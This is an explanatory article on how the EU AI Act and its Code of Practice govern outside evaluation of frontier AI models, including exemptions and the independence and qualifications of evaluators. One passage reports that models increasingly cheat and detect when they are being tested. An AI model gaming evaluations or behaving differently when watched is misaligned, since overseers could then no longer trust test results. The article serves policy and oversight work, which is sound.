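# Third-party auditing of frontier AI models under the EU AI Act: who may evaluate, and who must act on the findings

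## The law, the companies and the bodies involved

In third-party auditing of a frontier AI model, people outside the company that built the model test it or check the company's claims about it. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how developers can comply. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers through its AI Office.

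Suppose a company plans to release a new model in two weeks. A small outside testing firm finds that a user with modest skills can get past the model's refusals and obtain working help with an attack on a hospital's computer network. The firm reports this to the company. The case raises three questions: who had to give the firm access to the model, who has to act on its report, and who checks on the company if it releases the model unchanged.

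The AI Act does not require a company to give an outside testing firm access to its model, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions. If the firm finds a weakness, the company must deal with it. Article 55, the Act's central provision on frontier models, gives the firm no duties and no say over the model's release. The Commission is responsible for checking that the company complies.

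### Which models the Act covers

A general-purpose AI model is, roughly, one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that its developer or others can build into many different products. The Act has a narrower category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators measure with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also decide to include a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel.

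Judging capabilities is slow and open to dispute, so the Act adds a presumption that anyone with the training records can apply. If training a model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in total, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A developer can contest this but, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. A model below the threshold can still fall into the systemic-risk category by either of the two routes, and the Commission must update the threshold when hardware and training methods make it out of date.

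The law also defines "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market (through the model's reach, or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole), and be able to spread at scale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the examples the Commission gave when enforcement began: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the model, cyber offence (which would include the hospital attack), harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

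The AI Act's scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company cannot easily avoid the law by using a frontier model only in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own AI system and made that system available or put it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

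How the Act applies before a model's release is less clear. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which only makes sense if some of the assessment happens before release. The finding in the example arrives during that period.

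### What the developer must do

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- (a) They must evaluate the model, with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do what it should not, and the provider has to keep a record of it.
- (b) They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
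- (c) They must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- (d) They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These obligations are in addition to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

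In the example, duty (a) covers the search for the weakness. Duty (b) covers the company's response, since a company that knows of a dangerous flaw and leaves it alone is not mitigating the risk. Duty (c) probably does not apply yet, because nothing has gone wrong outside a test. But duty (b) is broadly worded and sets no deadline, required fix or level of risk at which a release must stop.

Article 55 also does not specify who does the testing. The only indication is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which explain the law's aims and help courts interpret it but create no duties. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 114* says providers should perform the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and should test adversarially "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On a plain reading, the "or"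 allows a company to satisfy the Act by testing thoroughly with its own staff, and nothing in Article 55 or Recital 114 gives an outside testing firm grounds to claim access.

### The Code of Practice

The Code fills some of that gap. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared through a multi-stakeholder process. It was published on 10 July 2025 and has three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here, concerns only the small number of companies that come under Article 55.

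A company that follows this chapter writes two main documents. The Framework is its standing description of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The Model Report covers a single model and explains what risks it poses, how the company assessed them, and why it considers them acceptable. The report covers external evaluations, and the company must submit it before release, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

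The Code has modest legal effect. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet its legal duties, to the extent that the standard covers those duties. Following a code brings no such presumption, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes have "limited legal effect". The benefit to signatories is practical. They know in advance what the regulator will look at, because the European Commission has promised to concentrate its enforcement against them on whether they adhere to the Code.

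In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The safety rules bind fewer companies in practice than the list suggests, because many signatories are small firms and the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats that chapter as optional for providers that neither have a model with systemic risk nor intend to build one.

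Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and no large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list. In July 2026 Meta announced that it was signing a different code under the AI Act, which Reinisch (2026) discussed in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. That code covers labelling AI-generated content and has nothing to do with evaluating frontier models.

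A company that has not signed the Code has the same four duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but Article 55 does not define what is adequate. The company could commission outside evaluations as proof, or it could cite recital 114 to argue that its internal tests are enough. So if the company in the example has not signed, the testing firm may well have been involved only because the company chose to invite it.

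### Who does what

The same five actors turn up at every stage of a finding's path.

| Actor | Who they are | Their part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that develops the model and places it on the EU market | Gives access, receives the finding, has to reduce the risk |
| Independent external evaluator | A person or body with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider | Tests the model and reports to the provider |
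| AI Office and Commission | The AI Office supervises; formal decisions are the Commission's | Can demand information, evaluate the model, require changes and impose fines |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts who advise the AI Office | Can warn the AI Office formally of a systemic risk |
| Commission-appointed expert | An independent expert whom the Commission selects | Evaluates the model on the Commission's behalf |

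The table omits national authorities because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems in their own countries. Much therefore depends on the Commission's AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Digital Omnibus added a clause to the Act entitling the AI Office to adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause guarantees no particular sum. The office can at least receive information from people other than the provider, through a new complaint tool and a new confidential whistleblower tool (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

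The scientific panel has 60 members with two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, and its fields include evaluation methods and technical auditing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Outside evaluators and Commission-appointed experts may do much the same technical work, but they work for different parties. The provider selects the outside evaluator and decides what to show them. An appointed expert works for the Commission, which can draw these experts from the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the provider in the example withheld the finding, an appointed expert could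 repeat the test without the provider's voluntary cooperation, provided the Commission had reason to investigate.

### Evaluation, audit and conformity assessment

People in this field use "audit" loosely, often for any test by an outsider. In a model evaluation, somebody tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The firm that got hospital-hacking help out of the model was doing an evaluation. An audit is wider, with an independent party checking a company's claims and practices against a standard. An auditor might ask whether the company ran the tests that its Model Report describes, whether the security controls in its Framework exist, and what happened to the last evaluator's findings. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention audits.

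Conformity assessment is the procedure in EU product law by which a manufacturer shows before sale that its product meets the legal requirements. The AI Act uses it for high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in regulated products. Sometimes the manufacturer may do the assessment itself, but in other cases it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments and that can issue or refuse a certificate.

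A frontier model needs no such certificate before release. Article 55 does not require a conformity assessment, and the Digital Omnibus's new annex on what notified bodies may assess covers AI in regulated products and biometric systems. The annex includes a code for systems built on general-purpose models, so a notified body might examine a medical device with a language model inside. It would be assessing the device, however, and the underlying model's systemic risks would still be for the model's provider and the Commission to address. A signatory submits its Model Report to inform the AI Office and does not have to wait for approval. The company in the example can therefore launch on its own judgement that the risk is acceptable, and answer for that judgement afterwards.

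### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from the day of release, while providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left these dates alone. Its well-known postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk systems. It did not amend the articles that define models with systemic risk and set their providers' duties, nor those that give the Commission its powers over them. The one direct change is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. In the original wording of the EU AI Act (2024), the Commission could approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity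 within the Union". The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, in which the member states sit, and publishes the result. One route by which the Code might have gained force beyond its signatories has therefore closed. (Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, a leftover that the legislators did not tidy up.)

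The Omnibus also gave the AI Office detailed powers over AI systems, as distinct from models, where the same company or group makes both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office can inspect business premises and appoint external auditors for these systems. A chatbot running on its maker's own model can fall under the rules for both systems and models.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, within a month of the Commission gaining its new powers over models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one group of requests, it asked providers about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers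 of some of the most advanced models.

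## When a developer must bring in outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that has signed the Code of Practice to have qualified independent outside evaluators assess its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff. The company does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one in that respect, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

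### What the rule requires

Outside evaluation is required in addition to internal evaluation, so a developer needs both, no matter how large its in-house team is or how good the outside firm is.

The company must determine separately for each risk whether it needs outside evaluators. Every signatory must examine four risks from the Commission's list of examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also examine any other systemic risk it identifies for the particular model. A company that hires only a biosecurity laboratory has therefore covered just part of the list. The Code sets no minimum number of evaluators per risk, but its reporting rules refer to "at least one", so a single qualified firm appears to be enough.

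The rule applies during the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. The signatory must repeat the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and generally every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones run at set points in training, without involving outsiders. An outside firm may therefore first see a model shortly before release, as in the hospital example.

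### The exemption for similarly safe models

Developers often release several sizes of a model together, and testing each one from scratch would repeat a lot of work. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Claude family as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest model, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it should have little more to do for those two.

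The comparison is with what Appendix 2.1 calls a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, but for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A rival's closed model will therefore rarely qualify. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

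Appendix 2.2 then sets tests for the new model:

- **Risk scenarios.** The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- **Benchmark scores.** The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
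- **Known differences.** The company knows of no difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

The new model must pass all of them. Because benchmarks are imprecise and a company may not know everything about the reference model, the company must also build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figure for the margin. Under the Code, the comparison is between single versions of models, so a company that sells one version with full safeguards and another with fewer must justify each one separately.

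These tests do not require that an outsider ever examined the reference model. A model from before July 2025 qualifies without any assessment under the Code. This gap should shrink with time, because newer models will tend to outscore the old ones and fail the benchmark test. A more lasting problem is that Appendix 2 does not expressly stop a company from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one, so increases that are negligible one at a time could add up over several releases.

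The company also makes the comparison itself and only has to justify the result in its Model Report. It has good reasons to want the exemption, because it also removes the duties to give outsiders free access to the model after release and to publish a summary of the Model Report.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a flagship model that meets the conditions for a reference model. It now plans to release a smaller model with extra training in programming and computer security. The company runs the same benchmarks on both, with these invented scores out of 100:

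| Benchmark | Flagship | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Biology | 61 | 52 | −9 |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear topics | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| Cyber offence | 47 | 63 | +16 |

The company estimates that measurement error could shift the difference between the models' scores by up to 3 points. To be careful, it claims the exemption only where the new model scores at least 5 points lower. The Code treats CBRN as one risk, so a low biology score alone would not be enough. The new model clears the margin on general capabilities, biology and the other CBRN topics. If the new model also has the same biology safeguards as the flagship, and the company can foresee no new way for someone to misuse it, the company needs no outside evaluator for biological risk.

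Cyber offence is different because the new model scores 16 points higher than the flagship, which is more than a minor increase. The extra security training is also a known difference that could raise the risk. The company must therefore bring in outside evaluators for cyber offence, and they might well find the hospital-network weakness.

The general capabilities score counts towards every risk. If the new model had scored 88 on general capabilities, the company would have struggled to claim the exemption for biology, even with the lower biology score. The exemption therefore suits smaller versions of an existing model much better than a new flagship.

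Suppose a researcher gets the flagship to give dangerous help with a pathogen months later. If the finding gives reasonable grounds to think the flagship's biological risk is unacceptable, the flagship no longer counts as a safe reference model for that risk. The company then has six months either to find another reference model that supports the exemption or to complete everything it skipped for the smaller model, including the outside evaluation. Appendix 2 does not require the company to withdraw the smaller model in the meantime.

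The six-month deadline applies only to the missing assessments. The company's general commitment to act on unacceptable risks continues during that time, so if the finding shows that the smaller model is dangerous too, the company cannot use the deadline as a reason to wait.

### When no evaluator can be found

A signatory can also go without an outside evaluator if it tried to appoint a qualified one and failed. It must have started its search early and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

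The Code suggests at least another 20 business days for the evaluation itself, for most risks and methods. Since the call and the tests could together take eight weeks, a search that starts two weeks before launch can hardly count as early.

A company that fails to find an outside evaluator must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much uncertainty to add, and the company chooses its own safety margin. Suppose the company in the worked example treats cyber risk as acceptable while the model's score plus the margin stays below 70. The new model scored 63. With a normal margin of 5, the total is 68 and the company can go ahead. Without an outside evaluation, it might raise the margin to 10, which brings the total to 73, and it then has to add safeguards or hold the model back. But if it raises the margin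 only to 6, the total is 69 and it can still launch.

This gives companies some incentive not to search hard for an evaluator. Hiring one costs money and may produce an unwelcome finding. A public call with low pay, a tight schedule or harsh confidentiality terms may attract nobody, and Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum for what the company must offer. The added uncertainty only changes the outcome if the model is already near the limit. If the company's own tests put the model far below it, the company loses almost nothing by going without an outside evaluator, even though one might have found that those tests were wrong.

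As a check on this, the company has to explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for the exemption. Under the Code, provisions should also be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a call for evaluators that is designed to fail should not count. Both checks depend on the AI Office verifying the company's account, for instance by asking which evaluators the company contacted and what terms it offered.

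The credibility of this excuse depends on how many evaluators there are. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, described the field as "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. The pool looked larger a year later. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the AI Office selected 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

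Not all of those 20 organisations are available testing firms, since the AI Office also selected for expertise in AI governance. A firm good at cyber testing may also know nothing about pathogens. Still, a large developer would now find it hard to claim that no qualified evaluator exists. A small developer may have a better case, since it has less to offer evaluators. Appendix 3.5 gives small and mid-sized companies no separate exemption, but they can contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources".

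### How the rule reached its final form

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission released in November 2024, contained a broader and vaguer commitment. Signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. This testing was meant to assess risks more accurately and give people outside the company some assurance. The draft listed no specific exemptions, although the wider measure on independent assessment applied only "as appropriate".

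The drafters asked for comments on when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and on how the Code should deal with the immaturity of the evaluation industry. The two exemptions in the final Code correspond closely to those questions.

In feedback on the first draft, some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). All of them asked for more detail on what makes an outside assessor adequate. The explanatory note does not identify which views came from industry and which from civil society.

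Later publications from the two sides give some idea of the disagreement. Besides the shortage of assessors, the Frontier Model Forum pointed to a lack of technical standards, which can lead assessors to design their studies inconsistently. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on mandatory outside tests. On the civil society side, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) used the Code's rules on external evaluation as a reference point for eight developers, four of which had not signed the Code. The institute was in effect expecting outside testing of any frontier developer.

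The second draft took a middle course, requiring a signatory to bring in outside evaluators for a risk unless it had the expertise and information to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. Similarity to an existing model was enough to show that there was no added risk. Models counted as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have "a very similar risk profile", and a signatory in doubt could ask the AI Office. If a good-faith search for an evaluator failed, the signatory could rely on its internal assessment and explain why.

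The third draft, of March 2025, dropped the second draft's performance indicators (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). One of them had been an external auditor's finding that a company's Framework was adequate or that the company was following it. The idea of comparing models was also still changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample Framework, apparently for this draft, with a heading for "safely derived models". In the version METR (2025) released after the final Code, that heading became "similarly safe or safer models".

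Compared with the second draft, the final text is stricter in some places and looser in others. A company can no longer point to just any similar model on the market and must use a reference model that it knows in detail. The rules on a failed search for outside evaluators are also stricter, with the 20-day example and the duty to account for added uncertainty. The text is looser about what outsiders must do. They now only have to carry out model evaluations, whereas the second draft had them conduct "relevant parts of risk assessment", which could include working out how a harm might come about. A company that lacks its own experts also no longer needs an outsider for that reason alone, if its model is similarly safe.

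Some groups wanted a purely voluntary commitment, and others wanted outsiders to review a company's whole case for release. Neither got what they wanted, though the commitment applies only to companies that sign. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". An obvious constraint was the Act itself, which does not require outside evaluators.

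### How far the Act itself requires outsiders

Article 55(1)(a), the duty to evaluate models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, would be the natural place for a requirement to use outside evaluators. "State-of-the-art" describes the methods of testing, however, and recital 114 accepts internal testing as an alternative. Both points weigh against an argument that somebody could make if outside evaluation becomes normal among frontier developers, namely that it is then part of the state of the art.

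The AI Office relies on a different provision, Article 55(1)(b). In October 2026 the European Commission called involving external evaluators "a key element" for assessing and mitigating systemic risks, "as set out in" that provision and specified in the Code. Point (b) does not mention evaluators either, but the AI Office appears to regard outside evaluation as an important part of doing this properly.

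Point (b) is the better basis because it requires a result. If a company's own tests cannot credibly show how dangerous its model is, the company has not adequately assessed the risk, and an outside evaluation may be the only practical remedy. Outside evaluators can therefore be necessary in a particular case, but this argument does not establish a general duty to use them, and a statement on the Commission's website cannot add one to the Act. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), for the workshop on evaluators, made a more cautious claim, presenting external evaluations as part of how the Code lets providers demonstrate compliance.

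Appendix 3.5 does not apply to a company that has not signed the Code. The company does not have to run a public call for evaluators, compare its model with a reference model or claim an exemption. But it still has to show that its own approach is adequate, and if it uses no outside evaluators, it should expect questions about why its internal tests are credible. Its best answer would be to provide some of the same assurance by other means, such as detailed test records that the AI Office can check or a testing team that is well insulated from the people who decide on the launch. It could also use the Code's reasoning and argue that its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed thoroughly.

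The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that meets every condition for an exemption from external evaluation could therefore still face the argument that it needed an outside evaluator to comply with Article 55(1)(b) for a particular model and risk.

A harmonised standard could eventually give signatories and non-signatories the same criteria for when outside evaluation is necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put the adoption of such standards at three years or more. Until then, if the company in the hospital example has not signed the Code and refuses to give the testing firm access, the Commission would have to examine the company's own assessment and show that it was inadequate without outside help.

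## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator

Under the Code of Practice, an outside evaluator must be independent of the company whose model it tests and have the right qualifications for the risk in question. The company chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge whether the evaluator meets these conditions. No EU body licenses evaluators of frontier models or publishes a register of approved ones, although the AI Office has proposed a system for scoring them.

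### What independence means

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching conclusions or making recommendations.

The glossary does not explain the three kinds of dependence, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear:

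- An evaluator is financially dependent if it needs the company's money to stay in business.
- It is operationally dependent if it cannot function without the company's staff, premises or systems.
- Management dependence exists if the company can appoint, dismiss or instruct the people who run the evaluator.

The definition also rules out dependence on the developer's subsidiaries and associates, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by paying its evaluator through a subsidiary. In accounting, an associate is usually a business that another company influences significantly but does not control. The definition does not mention the developer's own shareholders.

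The Code does not forbid the company from paying its evaluator, and Appendix 3.5 requires the company to supply resources, including enough computing power. An evaluator is financially dependent if it could not afford to lose the company's business.

The second part of the definition covers evaluators that are financially secure but have signed away control of their findings, for instance in a contract that lets the company edit the report. To prevent this, the Code requires contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. Both are compulsory because they follow the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. The Code does not prescribe their contents. In the hospital example, a sensible contract would make the testing firm's fee payable whatever the firm found, and would let the company point out factual errors but not rewrite the conclusions.

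The definition protects an evaluator's conclusions more clearly than its choice of what to test. Suppose the company had hired the firm only to check whether the model writes malicious software. The firm could have reached its conclusion freely and still never discovered that the model helps people break into hospital networks.

### What qualifications an evaluator needs

Appendix 3.5 sets three requirements for evaluators:

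1. They must have significant expertise in the particular systemic risk, and be technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models.
2. They must have appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external.
3. They must have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to any.

The first requirement combines two kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. A hospital security specialist may know how attackers get into a network, but not how to make a language model show everything it can do. Getting a model to show its full abilities is becoming harder. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described models that cheat more and detect when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to work out how a model that behaves well during a test would behave outside it.

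METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) illustrates the other two requirements in practice. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and applies them to unreleased models and its relationships with developers. It mainly aims to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, but limiting who knows what also reduces the damage a disloyal insider could do. A professor with two doctoral students could have the necessary expertise but struggle to offer comparable protection.

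Appendix 3.4 adds some indicative credentials for both internal and external evaluation teams. One is a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. Another is having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The last is three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new for that, equivalent experience from study or a neighbouring field.

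Any one of these credentials is enough, and they apply to the team as a whole. A virologist and an engineer who has built a well-known test could therefore qualify together, even if neither could do the evaluation alone. Some existing evaluators clearly have the second credential. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* names two outside tests that the company uses: METR's time horizon evaluation, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

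The credentials are a good way to exclude plainly unqualified people, but they are weak evidence of how well an evaluator works. An experienced team can run a careless test, and outsiders may struggle to check its record because so much of the work is confidential. The AI Office has recognised this difficulty. In a November 2026 call for workshop participants, the European Commission asked how to account for work done under confidentiality agreements when judging the expertise of embedded evaluators, who spend an extended period inside a company.

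The Code also leaves some checks to the evaluator. The company must make sure that an evaluation has enough staff, for example, but may accept an outside evaluator's own assurance that it does. However, if the evaluator's staff might gain access to the unreleased model's parameters, the company must run background checks on them, as it would for its own employees.

### Who decides whether an evaluator qualifies

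A company that has signed the Code must justify its choice of evaluator in its Model Report. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore question the choice, but often only late, because it receives the Model Report shortly before release, when the evaluator has usually finished. If the AI Office then found the evaluator unsuitable, the company would need a new evaluation just before launch.

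The closest thing to an official list of evaluators is the AI Office's Network of Evaluators. The European Commission says that members joined by giving their consent when they took part in a workshop in December 2024 or April 2025, and that more than 70 organisations attended the first workshop. Membership shows only that an organisation took part and agreed to join, so it does not establish that the organisation is qualified or independent.

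*AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the network's members had reviewed outside evaluations of leading companies' models, and that the Commission planned to use the results in a legal act on how to conduct evaluations. Peer review can catch a badly designed test, which a list of credentials cannot. It is less useful for detecting whether an evaluator was lenient with a client, because the reviewers mostly see the tests the evaluator chose to run.

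Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluation organisations have adopted. It includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest, and some evaluators publish their answers. A company could use these answers to support its choice of evaluator, though someone still has to decide whether a disclosed conflict matters.

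### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office wants a more systematic way to make that decision. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented proposed requirements for external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. It published a report on 21 October. According to the European Commission, the aim is to develop and communicate "(parts of) a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence criteria". The bracketed wording would allow the AI Office to keep some of the system confidential.

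The proposal's qualification criteria closely follow the Code's and cover domain expertise and evaluation skills. On independence, the AI Office expects evaluators to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence", while the Code uses the narrower term "dependence". A large consultancy that would survive losing a client does not depend on it, but wanting to keep that client could still influence its work. If the AI Office applied "influence" strictly, fewer evaluators would count as independent than under the Code's definition.

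Participants' comments concentrated on the same area. The Commission's summary mentions positive feedback, questions and concerns, and singles out suggestions about the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. This focus is understandable, because many evaluators have some financial tie to a developer, and it is hard to exclude the worrying ties without excluding most of the field. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in its report, which it describes as a statement of its current views that may change as the field develops.

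Scores have an advantage over a simple pass or fail, because dependence comes in degrees. They also create a design problem, which a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system scores evaluators from 0 to 5 on each of its two headings and requires at least 3:

| Evaluator | Qualification | Independence | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert firm with one dominant client | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
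| University group with less experience | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

If the pass mark applies to the average, both evaluators pass, because the expert firm's skill makes up for its reliance on a single client. If it applies to each heading separately, only the university group passes. The Code's wording supports separate pass marks, since it requires evaluators to be both independent and adequately qualified, and nothing in it suggests that more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

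Companies that have signed the Code would have good reason to heed the scores, even though the scores would not be a licence. In the recitals to the safety chapter, signatories recognise that they should interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. A workshop report is a weak form of guidance, but a company that hired a low-scoring evaluator would still have trouble justifying the choice to the office that devised the scores.

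It is less clear whether the public will ever see a ranking of evaluators. In the November call on embedded evaluations, the AI Office was still asking what role, "if any", public qualification tiers could play and who could grade the evaluators, mentioning itself as one possibility. The criteria for Commission-appointed experts are a separate matter, which the AI Office expressly left out of the July workshop.

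### Who does this work and who pays

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an American non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Demand for their work is growing. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

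METR, one of the best-known evaluators, lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations on its website. It has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its money comes from donors, including several foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part comes from a contract with the AI Office for technical help on assessing loss of control. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

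METR accepts significant free use of AI companies' models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers gave the organization ongoing free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator known for its work on deceptive behaviour by models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. The argument has some force because evaluation takes skilled people and a lot of time, and an industry funded by donations can grow only as fast as its donors allow.

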